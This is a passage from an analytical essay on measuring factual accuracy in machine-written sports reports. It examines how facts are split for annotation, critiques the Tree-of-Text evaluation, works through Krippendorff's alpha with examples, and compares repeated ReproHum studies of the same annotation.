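Krishna and colleagues compared clauses only with whole summaries, so their results don't show that the smallest units are best. They avoided splitting down to names and numbers because of the cost, so their method would probably treat "Lee scored 24 points on 9-of-15 shooting" as one unit. The two conditions also differed in more than unit size. One used a rating scale and the other a yes-or-no question, and the ratings for the stories came from an earlier study with different annotators. Averaging over clauses also reduces the spread by itself, because an annotator who is too strict on one clause may be too lenient on another.

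The study does support dividing the text into units before annotators judge it. Krishna and colleagues' annotators all judged the same units, so they couldn't disagree about how many there were, as the doctors did. Krishna and colleagues also point out that every unit has the same weight, although some matter much more than others. This limitation applies to fact counts in general. Naming the wrong winner counts as one contradicted fact, and so does giving a substitute one rebound too many.

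### Facts cut out of their sentence

A fact that is too small can lose the words that made it true or false. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFACT*, studied this in language models' answers to everyday questions. An existing program, SAFE, had split the answers into 451 facts, and four annotators checked whether each one still had its original meaning. About 13 percent were incomplete. Of these, 51 percent had lost a condition, 38 percent contained an ambiguous expression and 6 percent were comparisons with one side missing. For example, one answer predicted that the price of gold could fall by 20 to 50 percent or more if people no longer wanted gold jewellery, but SAFE left out the condition about jewellery.

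Liu, Zhang and colleagues then had annotators restore the missing context in a second, larger set of facts from answers especially prone to these problems. When they checked the facts against web pages before and after the repair, about 25 percent of the repaired facts received a different verdict. The number of supported facts fell sharply and the number of contradicted facts rose, so the incomplete facts had made the answers look more accurate than they were. Because of how they chose the answers, the 25 percent can't be applied to ordinary text, but incomplete facts probably make ordinary text look more accurate than it is too.

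Suppose a report written from a box score says Lee scored 24 points in the first half, when 24 was his total for the game and he scored some of them after half-time. An annotator who reduces this to "Lee, 24 points" will find the number in Lee's row and count a supported fact. Splitting too finely therefore tends to raise precision, while splitting too coarsely tends to lower it. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) concludes that neither extreme is ideal when splitting claims for fact-checking. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that work from 2025 found the best size depends on the program that does the checking.

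### Rules for an annotation guide

An annotation guide for box scores needs a rule for each of these cases. The following rules would work, although most have alternatives.

- **Numbers.** Each number is one fact, so "9-of-15" is two. If both numbers in a score are wrong, there are two contradicted facts, as in Thomson and Reiter's guidelines.
- **Modifiers.** A modifier that changes what a number refers to, such as "in the first half", belongs to the same fact as the number. One that the annotator can check by itself, such as "off the bench", is a separate fact.
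- **Calculations.** A result, ranking or total is a separate fact if the table contains everything needed to work it out. A margin given alongside the score is not. Annotators calculate from the table, never from other numbers in the text.
- **Repetition.** A fact counts once per report, and annotators record repetitions separately.
- **Vague words.** These stay out of both counts unless the guide gives a threshold, for example that a team "dominated" if it won by at least 20 points.
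- **Background knowledge.** The guide lists what annotators may assume, such as the six-foul limit.
- **Wrong names.** If changing one name would make several statements true, the name is one contradicted fact and the statements are left out of both counts. This avoids giving the writer credit for another player's statistics.

Under these rules, the sentence about Lee has 5 supported facts and 1 contradicted fact.

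Annotators don't always follow written rules. Thomson and Reiter's annotators had all passed a qualifying test, but some still marked scores like "30-20" as one error when both numbers were wrong, and the researchers had to correct this afterwards. A safer method is for researchers to divide the text into facts themselves, as Krishna and colleagues did, and have annotators label each fact as supported, contradicted or unsupported. Annotators may still disagree about whether a fact is right, but they all work from the same list. This takes more preparation, and the researchers' choice of unit still affects the precision, so they should publish the list of facts along with the counts.

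## What have the counts shown about reports by language models?

The counts from 2017 to 2022 cover reports by neural networks that researchers had trained on sports reports. *Tree-of-Text* applied the method to gpt-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model that needs only a prompt to write a match report. The paper appeared online in April 2026, but the researchers presented the work in July 2025. The model is also small and dates from 2024, so the paper's results are a poor guide to how many mistakes the best current models make. They are more useful for comparing ways of prompting the same model.

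### How the system writes a report

Language models can misread a large table, so the system, also called Tree-of-Text, first breaks it into smaller ones. The model receives all the tables for a match and chooses up to five operations, such as selecting certain rows, counting how often a value occurs or sorting by a column. Each operation produces a new table, and the model chooses operations for that table in turn, so the process branches like a tree. A branch ends when the model chooses to write or the branch reaches a depth limit of five. The model then writes a paragraph about the last table in each branch and merges the paragraphs into one report.

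In the merging step, the researchers prompt the model to include everything from the paragraphs, which favours a high number of supported facts. When they limited the tree to three levels and three branches, the average number of records extracted from a badminton report fell from 15.78 to 13.89.

They compared the system with three other prompting methods that also used gpt-4o-mini. Chain-of-Thought has the model reason step by step before it writes. Tree-of-Thought has it explore several lines of reasoning and abandon the weaker ones. Like the system, Chain-of-Table reduces the table through operations, but in a single sequence without branches.

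### What the annotators counted

The human evaluation used ten matches from each of three datasets. The baseball matches came from the MLB dataset, and the basketball matches came from RotoWire-FG, Wang's extended version of RotoWire. The badminton matches came from ShuttleSet+, a new dataset of 58 matches with human-written reports from sports websites. The ShuttleSet+ tables describe the last stroke of every rally.

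Each match had five texts, one by a human and one by each of the four methods. The three annotators checked every text in full and had no separate class for statements that the tables neither supported nor contradicted. Their agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79).

The table below shows the average counts per report. The last column gives factual precision, calculated from these averages.

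| Sport | Text | Supported | Contradicted | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badminton | Human-written | 3.78 | 0.78 | 83% |
| | Chain-of-Thought | 3.67 | 2.33 | 61% |
| | Tree-of-Thought | 6.56 | 2.33 | 74% |
| | Chain-of-Table | 7.00 | 2.11 | 77% |
| | Tree-of-Text | 8.22 | 1.00 | 89% |
| Basketball | Human-written | 9.00 | 0.44 | 95% |
| | Chain-of-Thought | 10.22 | 2.11 | 83% |
| | Tree-of-Thought | 14.67 | 1.44 | 91% |
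| | Chain-of-Table | 11.11 | 0.56 | 95% |
| | Tree-of-Text | 13.33 | 0.44 | 97% |
| Baseball | Human-written | 6.67 | 0.33 | 95% |
| | Chain-of-Thought | 13.44 | 1.67 | 89% |
| | Tree-of-Thought | 11.00 | 1.44 | 88% |
| | Chain-of-Table | 7.89 | 0.89 | 90% |
| | Tree-of-Text | 7.11 | 0.89 | 89% |

In badminton, Tree-of-Text's reports had the most supported facts and less than half as many contradicted facts as any other method's. In basketball, Tree-of-Thought's reports had slightly more supported facts than Tree-of-Text's but three times as many contradicted ones. Chain-of-Table's basketball reports were nearly as accurate as Tree-of-Text's but had fewer supported facts.

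In baseball, Tree-of-Text had the fewest supported facts of the four methods and tied with Chain-of-Table for the fewest contradicted facts. All four had a precision of 88 to 90 percent, so a fact in a Tree-of-Text report was about as likely to be wrong as one from the other methods. Its contradicted count was low because the annotators found few facts in its reports.

The researchers print three of the reports on one badminton match, which Akane Yamaguchi won 21-11, 21-13 against Chen Yufei. The Chain-of-Table report gives the scores as 12-8 and 21-17 to Yamaguchi. The Tree-of-Text report gives both scores correctly but states that she won 16 rallies in the first set. She must have won 21, because every rally in badminton earns a point. The human-written report spends much of its length on her style of play and the next day's final, which helps explain why human-written badminton reports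 have so few supported facts. By the researchers' count, the Chain-of-Table report has seven errors and the Tree-of-Text report has one. This match is not typical, because the gap is much wider than the one between the averages of 2.11 and 1.00.

### How many ratings are behind the averages?

The stated design should give 30 ratings per average, but 18 of the 30 averages in the table are impossible with that many. All 30 are possible with nine ratings each. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) describes the general method for finding such discrepancies.

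The GRIM test requires whole-number data and a known sample size (*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience*, 2026). Fact counts are whole numbers, so when an average count fails the test, the most likely explanation is that the sample size is wrong. Brown and Heathers found at least one impossible average in 36 of the 71 psychology articles they could test. They obtained the data for nine of those 36 articles and confirmed a reporting error in every one.

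Nine ratings could come from three annotators who each read three matches, or from nine matches with one agreed count each. The second explanation fits the badminton data, because the test set in *Tree-of-Text* has only nine badminton matches, one fewer than the ten in the stated design. Either way, there is less evidence than the stated design suggests.

### The annotators and the extraction program

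The researchers also scored the reports with relation generation, the metric by Wiseman and colleagues that extracts records from a text and looks them up in the table. They state that Tree-of-Text scores highest on this metric in basketball. Its precision is the highest, at 95.11 percent against 94.95 for Chain-of-Table. But the metric extracted fewer records from its reports than from those of the other three methods, even though the annotators ranked it second for supported facts.

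| Basketball reports | Supported facts (annotators) | Correct records (program) | Contradicted facts (annotators) | Wrong records (program) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Thought | 10.22 | 49.29 | 2.11 | 3.4 |
| Tree-of-Thought | 14.67 | 45.73 | 1.44 | 2.6 |
| Chain-of-Table | 11.11 | 36.94 | 0.56 | 2.0 |
| Tree-of-Text | 13.33 | 34.68 | 0.44 | 1.8 |

The last column can be calculated from the number of correct records and the precision. It ranks the methods in the same order as the annotators' contradicted counts. The supported counts differ most for Chain-of-Thought, which ranks first by the program's count and last by the annotators'.

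The paper doesn't explain the disagreement. One possible explanation is that Tree-of-Text's reports contain more calculated facts, since its operations include counting and sorting. The program can miss these because it only matches facts stated in the same form as in the table. Thomson and Reiter give the example of a "double-double", where a player reaches ten or more in two statistics, such as points and rebounds. A person can work this out from the box score, but the table has no record for the program to match.

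Annotators may also have counted a long list of statistics as one fact, or skipped some of it. This would have lowered their counts most for Chain-of-Thought's reports, which had the most records. Repetition could also have raised the program's count. In *Data-to-text Generation with Variational Sequential Planning*, repetition made the counts too high for two systems writing German basketball reports, one of which repeated the same record three times.

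The baseball results count against any explanation that depends on how each method writes. The program found between 80 and 85 records per baseball report for all four methods, while the annotators found 13.44 supported facts for Chain-of-Thought and only 7.11 for Tree-of-Text. If the program had missed Tree-of-Text's calculated facts, or the annotators had skipped more of Chain-of-Thought's statistics, the annotators should have found more supported facts for Tree-of-Text in baseball too. Chance is therefore a likely cause, especially if the annotators read only a few matches while the program scored the full test set, including 1,148 basketball reports.

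The program's error counts also differ from the annotators'. For Tree-of-Text's baseball reports, the program's figures imply about 12 wrong records per report, but the annotators found 0.89 contradicted facts per report. Some of the errors the program reports are false alarms. When Thomson and Reiter tested the metric on older basketball systems, 43 percent of the number errors it reported were not in their carefully checked list, but it also missed 66 percent of those that were. If the rates are similar here, the annotators overlooked many errors, and the contradicted counts in *Tree-of-Text* are too low.

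Tree-of-Text's precision of 98 percent in badminton is not evidence that its reports are accurate. No extraction program existed for badminton, so the researchers prompted a language model to extract the records. They gave it the full list of records in the tables and told it to output only records on that list. If the model followed this instruction, it would return only correct records, and even a report full of errors would have a precision of 100 percent.

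### Do the counts show fewer hallucinations?

The researchers conclude that their method "effectively includes more factual information" and reduces hallucinations, by which they mean contradicted facts. The claim about more information is true for badminton, partly true for basketball and false for baseball. More information is also not always better. *Data-to-text Generation with Variational Sequential Planning*, whose evaluation the researchers say they followed, recommends a supported count that is neither too high nor too low, because a very high count suggests that the system has chosen its facts poorly. *A Hierarchical Model for Data-to-Text Generation* (2019), which introduced RBF-2020, also warns against overloading reports with facts. Its extraction program found about 17 correct records in the average human-written RotoWire report, half as many as *Tree-of-Text*'s program found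 in the system's basketball reports.

The evidence for fewer contradicted facts is better, but it varies by sport and by comparison. In basketball, Tree-of-Text averaged 0.44 contradicted facts over nine ratings, or four in total, and Chain-of-Table averaged 0.56, or five in total. One more mark by one annotator would have made them equal. Chain-of-Thought had 19 in total, a difference too large for a single mark to explain.

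Even the badminton result could be due to chance. Across three annotators, Tree-of-Text had nine facts marked as contradicted and Chain-of-Table had 19. If these 28 marks were independent and equally likely to fall on either method, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9 percent of the time. The marks may not be independent, because annotators reading the same report will often mark the same error. The totals could then come from as few as three different errors for Tree-of-Text and seven for Chain-of-Table, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

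Adding the counts for the three sports makes the result for Tree-of-Text somewhat stronger. It has 21 contradicted facts, compared with 32 for Chain-of-Table, 47 for Tree-of-Thought and 55 for Chain-of-Thought. Its precision is 92 or 93 percent, the same as that of the human-written reports, while the other methods range from 82 to 88 percent. These results suggest that dividing the table helped gpt-4o-mini avoid contradictions, at least compared with Chain-of-Thought and Tree-of-Thought.

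The size of this effect remains unclear. The annotators judged one text per method for each match, although a language model can write a different report each time it receives the same prompt. The results include no significance tests and no measure of how much the counts varied between matches. They also omit report lengths, so a reader can't calculate an error rate per 100 words. The researchers acknowledge that their method's settings and prompts must be tuned manually for each dataset. If the other methods received less tuning, some of the difference may come from the tuning.

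Annotators also never judged the simplest alternative, which is to give the model the tables with a plain prompt. The program gave reports written from a prompt with a few examples a precision of 88.18 percent in baseball, compared with 87.04 for Tree-of-Text, and 94.48 percent in basketball, compared with 95.11. Dividing the table therefore made little difference, at least by this measure.

Compared with older systems, all four methods have very few contradicted facts. Thomson and Reiter found an average of 15 to 21 errors per basketball report for three neural systems from 2017 to 2020, and they estimated that a publishable sports story needs fewer than one. Tree-of-Text's 0.44 is below that threshold, but the two figures measure different things. Thomson and Reiter's annotators marked every untrue statement, including those the table could not settle, and were paid enough for about 25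 minutes' work per report. Some of the improvement is surely real, since gpt-4o-mini is a far more capable writer than those systems, but a less thorough search for errors would also lower the count.

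## What does Krippendorff's alpha say about the counts?

A fact count is of little use if another annotator would get a very different number. Researchers usually measure agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which was used for both the 0.79 in *Tree-of-Text* and the doctors' agreement on medical facts. Klaus Krippendorff developed it for content analysis, in which trained readers sort news articles and other texts into categories.

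A simpler measure is the percentage of texts for which the annotators give the same answer. It is misleading when one answer is very common. If most reports contain no contradicted facts, two annotators who enter 0 every time without reading the reports will agree perfectly. Alpha compares the annotators' disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance.

### Observed and expected disagreement

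The formula is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ ÷ *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ, the observed disagreement, is how much the annotators' counts for the same text differ. *D*ₑ, the expected disagreement, is how much any two counts in the data differ, regardless of text or annotator. For counts, both are usually averages of squared differences, as in the formula in *krippendorffsalpha*, an article on a software package that calculates the statistic.

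If the annotators always give the same count for the same text, *D*ₒ is 0 and alpha is 1. If two counts of the same text differ, on average, as much as two counts picked at random from the data, alpha is 0. If they differ more than that, alpha is negative.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators, and they don't all have to rate every text. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which four observers rate twelve items, but 7 of the 48 possible ratings are missing. The calculation leaves out one more rating, because it is the only one for its item and has nothing to be compared with, and uses the other 40. Alpha therefore suits crowdsourced studies, where different workers do different tasks.

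### When errors are rare

Suppose two annotators count the contradicted facts in ten reports. Both enter 0 for eight of them. Only the first annotator finds a contradicted fact in the ninth report, and only the second finds one in the tenth, so they agree on 80 percent of the reports.

The squared difference is 1 for two reports and 0 for the other eight, so *D*ₒ is 2/10, or 0.2. To find *D*ₑ, put all 20 counts together. Eighteen are 0 and two are 1. They form 190 pairs, of which 36 (18 × 2) combine a 0 with a 1, so *D*ₑ is 36/190, or 0.189. Therefore

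α = 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.189 = −0.06

Alpha is −0.06 despite 80 percent agreement because neither annotator confirmed the other's finding. Their counts show that both consider contradicted facts rare, but give no evidence that they can recognise the same one. If both had also found a contradicted fact in the eighth report, they would still agree on 80 percent of the reports, but alpha would be 0.41. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two observers agree on only 6 of 10 yes-or-no judgments, and alpha is 0.095, which is low but still higher than here.

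More texts don't help if errors stay just as rare. Suppose both annotators enter 0 for 98 of 100 reports, and each finds one contradicted fact in a different one of the remaining two. They agree on 98 percent of the reports, but alpha is just below 0. If both enter 0 for every report, alpha is undefined because the expected disagreement is also 0.

A low alpha for contradicted facts can mean that the annotators were careless, or that the texts had so few errors that one oversight lowered alpha a lot. The second possibility becomes more likely as language models improve.

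### How far apart are two counts?

In the example with ten reports, every count was 0 or 1, so it was obvious how to measure a difference. With larger counts, researchers have to choose a distance, which determines how serious each disagreement is.

Suppose one annotator finds 10, 20, 30 and 40 supported facts in four reports, and another finds 15, 30, 45 and 60. The second annotator may be splitting the text more finely. They rank the reports identically, and the correlation between their counts is a perfect 1. But the squared differences are 25, 100, 225 and 400, so *D*ₒ is 187.5. The average squared difference among all eight counts is 553.6, which gives

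α = 1 − 187.5 ÷ 553.6 = 0.66

This calculation uses interval distance, the squared difference between two counts. The table shows alpha under four common distances, both for this example and for Krippendorff's twelve items.

| Distance | Disagreement between counts *c* and *k* | Alpha, four reports | Alpha, Krippendorff's items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0 if they are equal, otherwise 1 | −0.04 | 0.743 |
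| Ordinal | squared difference in rank | 0.72 | 0.815 |
| Interval | (*c* − *k*)² | 0.66 | 0.849 |
| Ratio | ((*c* − *k*) ÷ (*c* + *k*))² | 0.72 | 0.797 |

Nominal distance is meant for categories without an order, such as types of error. It is unsuitable for counts because it makes 19 and 20 as far apart as 1 and 20. Ordinal distance is meant for ranks and rating scales. It depends on how often annotators use each number, so 3 and 20 are adjacent ranks if no annotator enters a number between them. Counts need interval or ratio distance, both of which take the size of the difference into account.

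Ratio distance suits supported facts better than interval distance if the texts vary greatly in length, because a difference of five matters more between 10 and 15 than between 55 and 60. It works badly for contradicted facts because the ratio distance between 0 and any other count is always 1. An annotator who finds one error and an annotator who finds twenty are therefore equally far from one who finds none. Interval distance is better when many counts are 0.

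Differences in scale like the one between 10 and 15 also occur in real data. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026), two language models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted errors in texts by 14 systems. On short descriptions written from the database Wikidata, the correlation between the two models' averages for the 14 systems was 0.93, but Gemini found more errors in every system's texts. For the system in which GPT-5.1 found the fewest errors, its average was 0.09 errors per description and Gemini's was 0.38. Interval alpha for the same 28 averages is only 0.28. Either model would do for ranking the systems, but they give very different estimates of how many errors a description contains.

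### What is a good alpha?

In his textbook *Content Analysis*, Krippendorff recommends relying on data only if alpha is at least 0.80, and drawing only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80. Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024), who built an online alpha calculator, cite the book's fourth edition (2019) as the source of the method.

The thresholds are conventions, and the choice of distance can put the same annotations above or below them. For Krippendorff's twelve items, ordinal and interval distance give alphas above 0.80, while nominal and ratio distance give alphas below it. The two annotators who found 10 to 40 and 15 to 60 facts have an alpha just below 0.667, although they agree completely about which reports contain more facts. Whether this level of agreement is good enough depends on what the counts are for.

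### The spread of the texts

Alpha also depends on which texts the researchers choose. The same disagreements between annotators give a higher alpha if the texts differ more from one another, because the expected disagreement is larger.

Suppose system A writes short reports and system B writes long ones. Two annotators count the supported facts in three reports by each system.

| | First annotator | Second annotator | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
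|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 4 | 2 | 1.6 | −0.25 |
| System B | 14, 15, 16 | 15, 16, 14 | 2 | 1.6 | −0.25 |
| Both systems | all six reports | all six reports | 2 | 56 | 0.96 |

Within each system, the annotators agree less than they would by chance about which report has more facts. Combining the six reports raises alpha to 0.96, although the counts stay the same. The higher figure is correct, but it shows only that the annotators can tell a short report from a long one.

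Something similar seems to have happened when Song and colleagues had the same two language models rate how much of the important content each text covered, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ordinal alpha was 0.28 for ice hockey reports, 0.37 for weather forecasts, 0.53 for chart captions, 0.62 for phone descriptions and 0.74 for Wikidata descriptions. For all the texts together it was 0.73, higher than in four of the five groups. Song and colleagues conclude that the models are "broadly consistent overall". But coverage differed a lot between the groups. GPT-5.1 gave one system's Wikidata descriptions an average rating of 4.61 and its weather forecasts 2.76. Some of the overall agreement therefore probably comes from both models rating Wikidata descriptions higher than weather forecasts, which doesn't help anyone compare two weather forecasts.

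Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting alpha separately for each dataset and, if there are enough texts, for each system. A low alpha within a system doesn't always mean the annotation is bad, since the system's texts may be very similar. Publishing the average difference between annotators in facts per text would make this clear. In the example above, that difference is 1.3 facts for each system and for both together.

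### Single ratings and averages

Studies of report-writing systems mostly publish averages, and an average can be stable even when the individual ratings are not. Suppose system A's reports really contain one more supported fact than system B's, and each rating is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2. With one rating per system, system B will come out ahead about 36 percent of the time, but with 60 independent ratings per system, this falls to about 0.3 percent.

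A standard formula, named after Spearman and Brown, estimates the reliability of the average of *k* annotators who rate the same text:

*k*α ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)α)

If alpha for single ratings is 0.5, the average of three annotators' ratings has a reliability of 0.75, and the average of ten has 0.91. These figures assume that the annotators' errors are independent. Adding more annotators does not remove mistakes that they all make.

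Song and colleagues measured agreement at three levels in the same study. Four systems wrote 240 texts from 60 sets of data, and three of the researchers marked the exact words that were wrong and gave each error a type. Their error types "incorrect fact" and "not checkable" correspond to contradicted and unsupported facts. The table shows alpha for individual tokens (words or parts of words), for the number of errors in each text, and for each system's average number of errors.

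| Level | Distance | All errors | Contradicted | Unsupported | Misleading | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | nominal | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Texts | interval | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Systems | interval | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.50 | −0.07 | 0.87 |

Alpha is lowest for tokens partly because annotators can find the same error but mark different words. For example, one might mark "5000 mAh" in a phone description and another "Li-Ion 5000 mAh". They disagree about some of the tokens, but both count one error. But equal counts can also hide real disagreements, because two annotators might each find one error in a text, but not the same one. For a text with 0.58 agreement between single annotators, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.80 for the three annotators' average.

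Alpha is highest for systems because random differences between annotators cancel out over many texts, and because two of the systems were much worse than the other two. Averaged over the five kinds of text, the annotators found 0.77 and 0.79 errors per text for the two best systems, and 1.98 and 2.56 for the others. Song and colleagues take the alpha of 0.90 as confirmation of their ranking. It supports the division into two good and two bad systems, but it is almost no evidence about which of the top two is better. If they calculated alpha from one average per system, two annotators' averages for the same system could typically differ by almost 0.4 errors per text at an alpha of 0.90, which is far more than the difference of 0.02 between the top two systems.

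Averaging didn't raise agreement on unsupported facts, where alpha was 0.53 for texts and 0.50 for systems. Some annotators may have been consistently stricter than others, a difference that averaging over more texts wouldn't remove. The systems may also have differed less in unsupported facts than in contradicted ones, which would reduce the expected disagreement and so lower alpha.

The alphas for misleading statements are close to 0 at every level. Song and colleagues attribute this to subjectivity, which is a better explanation than rarity, although rarity could also have played a part. GPT-5.1 found only 35 misleading statements in the 240 texts, but it found only 53 problems of the "other" type, such as bad grammar and repetition, and the annotators' alpha for those was 0.71 at the level of texts. Annotators can evidently agree on uncommon errors if the errors are easy to recognise.

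### High percentages beside low alphas

Zhou, You and colleagues (2026), in *LOOMSUM*, reported percent agreement alongside alpha. Three annotators checked claims from summaries of financial reports, which combine tables with long passages of prose. They rated from 1 to 5 how well the source supported each claim's numbers, its analysis, and the link between the two. Because these are ratings, not counts, Zhou and colleagues used ordinal distance for alpha.

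| What the annotators rated | Claims | All three ratings equal | All within one point | Ordinal alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 167 | 69.5% | 76.0% | 0.595 |
| Analysis | 171 | 71.9% | 75.4% | 0.479 |
| Link between numbers and analysis | 139 | 74.8% | 80.6% | 0.532 |

All three alphas are below 0.667, although the annotators gave identical ratings to about seven in ten claims. Agreement on the numbers is the lowest of the three by percentage but the highest by alpha.

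The alphas may be so low partly because when the annotators disagreed, they usually disagreed by a lot. The percentages in the fourth column are only slightly higher than those in the third, and of the 48 claims about analysis on which the annotators weren't unanimous, 42 had ratings at least two points apart. The annotators seem to have been choosing between "supported" and "unsupported" more than between neighbouring points on a scale. Most claims probably also received the same high rating, which would make agreement by chance common, but we can't tell from the percentages alone.

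Both statistics are needed, because the 71.9 percent alone would make agreement on analysis look good and the 0.479 might hide the fact that the annotators were unanimous on most claims. Zhou and colleagues calculated both from the ratings that the annotators gave independently, before they discussed claims that had received both a 1 and a 5 and settled on a rating. Calculating alpha after the discussion would have raised it without measuring how well the annotators agree by themselves.

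### The 0.79 in *Tree-of-Text*

The researchers behind *Tree-of-Text* report one alpha of 0.79 for supported and contradicted facts, and describe it as "within an acceptable range". By Krippendorff's thresholds, it just falls into the range for tentative conclusions. How reassuring it is depends on several things that the paper leaves out:

- The distance. Nominal alpha would be a severe test for counts of up to 15 facts, so 0.79 would be impressive. Interval alpha would be less demanding.
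- Whether the two counts have separate alphas. The figure could be the average of two alphas, or the researchers could have put all the counts into one calculation.
- The texts in the calculation. The average number of supported facts varies up to fourfold across sports and methods, so combining them would raise alpha in the same way as combining short and long reports.
- The number of ratings, which seems to be nine per average instead of the stated 30. If these nine are counts that the annotators agreed on together, alpha should come from their separate counts before that.
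- The uncertainty. With so few reports, a different selection could have produced a noticeably different alpha, and the paper gives no confidence interval.

The second point matters most for the claim that the system reduces hallucinations, because that claim depends on the counts of contradicted facts. Across all sports and sources, the reports average about 8.9 supported facts and 1.25 contradicted ones. If the researchers calculated a single alpha from both kinds of count, most of the expected disagreement would come from the gap between these two averages and from the large variation among the supported counts.

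The published averages allow a rough estimate of the effect. Treating all 30 as individual counts gives an expected disagreement of about 42. If two annotators' contradicted counts were unrelated, the average squared difference between them would probably be 3 or 4. Because contradicted counts would make up half of the data, this complete lack of agreement would lower the overall alpha by less than 0.05. An alpha of 0.79 could therefore reflect almost only how well the annotators agreed on the supported counts.

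The contradicted counts may well be reliable, but a reader can't tell from the alpha of 0.79. A separate alpha for each count in each sport would help. With the annotators' original counts, which would fit on a single page, a reader could answer almost all of these questions.

### Agreeing on a wrong answer

Alpha measures reliability, or whether annotators give the same answer. Validity is whether the answer captures what it is meant to capture. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text analysis program, Krippendorff points out that unreliable data make valid conclusions less likely. Reliable data can also be wrong, so Krippendorff distinguishes replicability from accuracy. Accuracy requires a trusted standard for comparison and suffers when annotators have a systematic bias.

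Suppose five basketball reports contain 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 unsupported facts, such as winning streaks, and no contradicted facts. Two annotators make a mistake that the 2021 form makes easy, and enter every unsupported fact as incorrect. Both annotators then count 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 incorrect facts, so alpha is 1, although the correct number of contradicted facts is 0 in every report.

Annotators can also agree because they check too little. Zhou and colleagues describe summaries of a bank's annual report that got individual facts right but connected them wrongly. The bank's loans had grown, which increased its interest income, while lower interest rates had reduced the yield on the loans. Two systems linked the fall in the yield to the growth in loans. Annotators who check each fact separately would agree that the source supports both the growth and the falling yield. For this reason, Zhou and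 colleagues had their annotators judge the link as a separate question.

Song and colleagues infer validity from reliability when they argue that high agreement between annotators protects "the validity of the final model rankings". High agreement does show that another of the three annotators wouldn't have ranked the systems very differently. But all three could have made the same mistakes, and people who have worked on the same project may well share assumptions about what counts as an error.

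To test validity, researchers need texts for which they know the correct counts. They could change a few numbers in accurate reports and see how many of the changes the annotators find. Two annotators who each find half of the changes may enter the same counts, and only a comparison with the list of changes would show that both counts are too low. If both missed the same half, adding ten more annotators with the same instructions and habits would probably make the average more precise, but it would still be too low.

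## Do the counts come out the same when the study is repeated?

Even when one group of annotators agree well with each other, another group may get different counts. Two laboratories tested this in 2023 by repeating the basketball half of the 2021 study, one at the University of Santiago de Compostela (González-Corbelle and colleagues) and one at Edinburgh Napier University (Watson and Gkatzia). Both gave new Mechanical Turk workers the same 400 sentences on the same form and ran the original researchers' script on the answers. ReproHum's rules barred the laboratories from discussing the work with each other.

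The table shows the average counts per sentence from the original study by Puduppully and Lapata and from both repeats. An asterisk marks a significant difference from Macro within the same study.

| Count | Source | Puduppully and Lapata | González-Corbelle and colleagues | Watson and Gkatzia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Human-written | 3.63 | 3.36 | 4.00 |
| | Templ | 7.57* | 6.27* | 6.32* |
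| | ED+CC | 3.92 | 4.42 | 5.10 |
| | RBF-2020 | 5.08* | 4.31 | 4.95 |
| | Macro | 4.00 | 4.08 | 4.55 |
| Contradicted | Human-written | 0.07 | 0.66 | 1.53 |
| | Templ | 0.08 | 0.90 | 1.36 |
| | ED+CC | 0.91* | 1.95* | 1.90 |
| | RBF-2020 | 0.67* | 1.22 | 1.76 |
| | Macro | 0.27 | 0.55 | 1.53 |

### What stayed the same

In all three studies, workers found the most supported facts in Templ's sentences and the fewest in the human-written ones. The five sources ranked in the same order in both repeats, and the original order differs only in that ED+CC came fourth instead of second. The average count over the five sources also changed little, from 4.8 supported facts per sentence in the original to 4.5 and 5.0 in the repeats.

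ED+CC had the most contradicted facts every time, and RBF-2020 the second most. Macro therefore always had the fewest of the three neural systems, which was Puduppully and Lapata's main claim about its accuracy.

### What changed

The average number of contradicted facts per sentence over the five sources rose from 0.40 in the original study to 1.06 in González-Corbelle and colleagues' repeat and 1.62 in Watson and Gkatzia's. For the reports written by journalists, it rose from 0.07 to 0.66 and 1.53. The factual precision of these reports was 98 percent in the original, but 84 and 72 percent in the repeats. The 72 percent was the lowest of the five sources in Watson and Gkatzia's study, just below the 73 percent of ED+CC, the neural system with the lowest precision.

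The order of the three sources with the fewest contradicted facts also changed. The human-written reports had the fewest in the original study, Macro in González-Corbelle and colleagues' repeat, and Templ in Watson and Gkatzia's.

ReproHum's organisers measure such changes with a coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores as a percentage of their average, adjusted for small samples. For two scores, it is almost exactly the difference between them as a percentage of their average. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, call values up to about 10 good, values up to about 30 medium and anything higher poor. For the three studies in the table, the coefficient is 9 to 16 for the supported counts and 45 to 119 for the contradicted counts. The values for the contradicted counts are higher partly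 because those counts started out small. A rise from 0.07 to 0.66 is large as a percentage but is only 0.59 facts per sentence, less than half of the drop in Templ's supported count from 7.57 to 6.27.

### Why the asterisks disappeared

In the original study, ED+CC and RBF-2020 both had significantly more contradicted facts than Macro. In González-Corbelle and colleagues' repeat, only the difference for ED+CC was significant. In Watson and Gkatzia's repeat, neither difference was significant.

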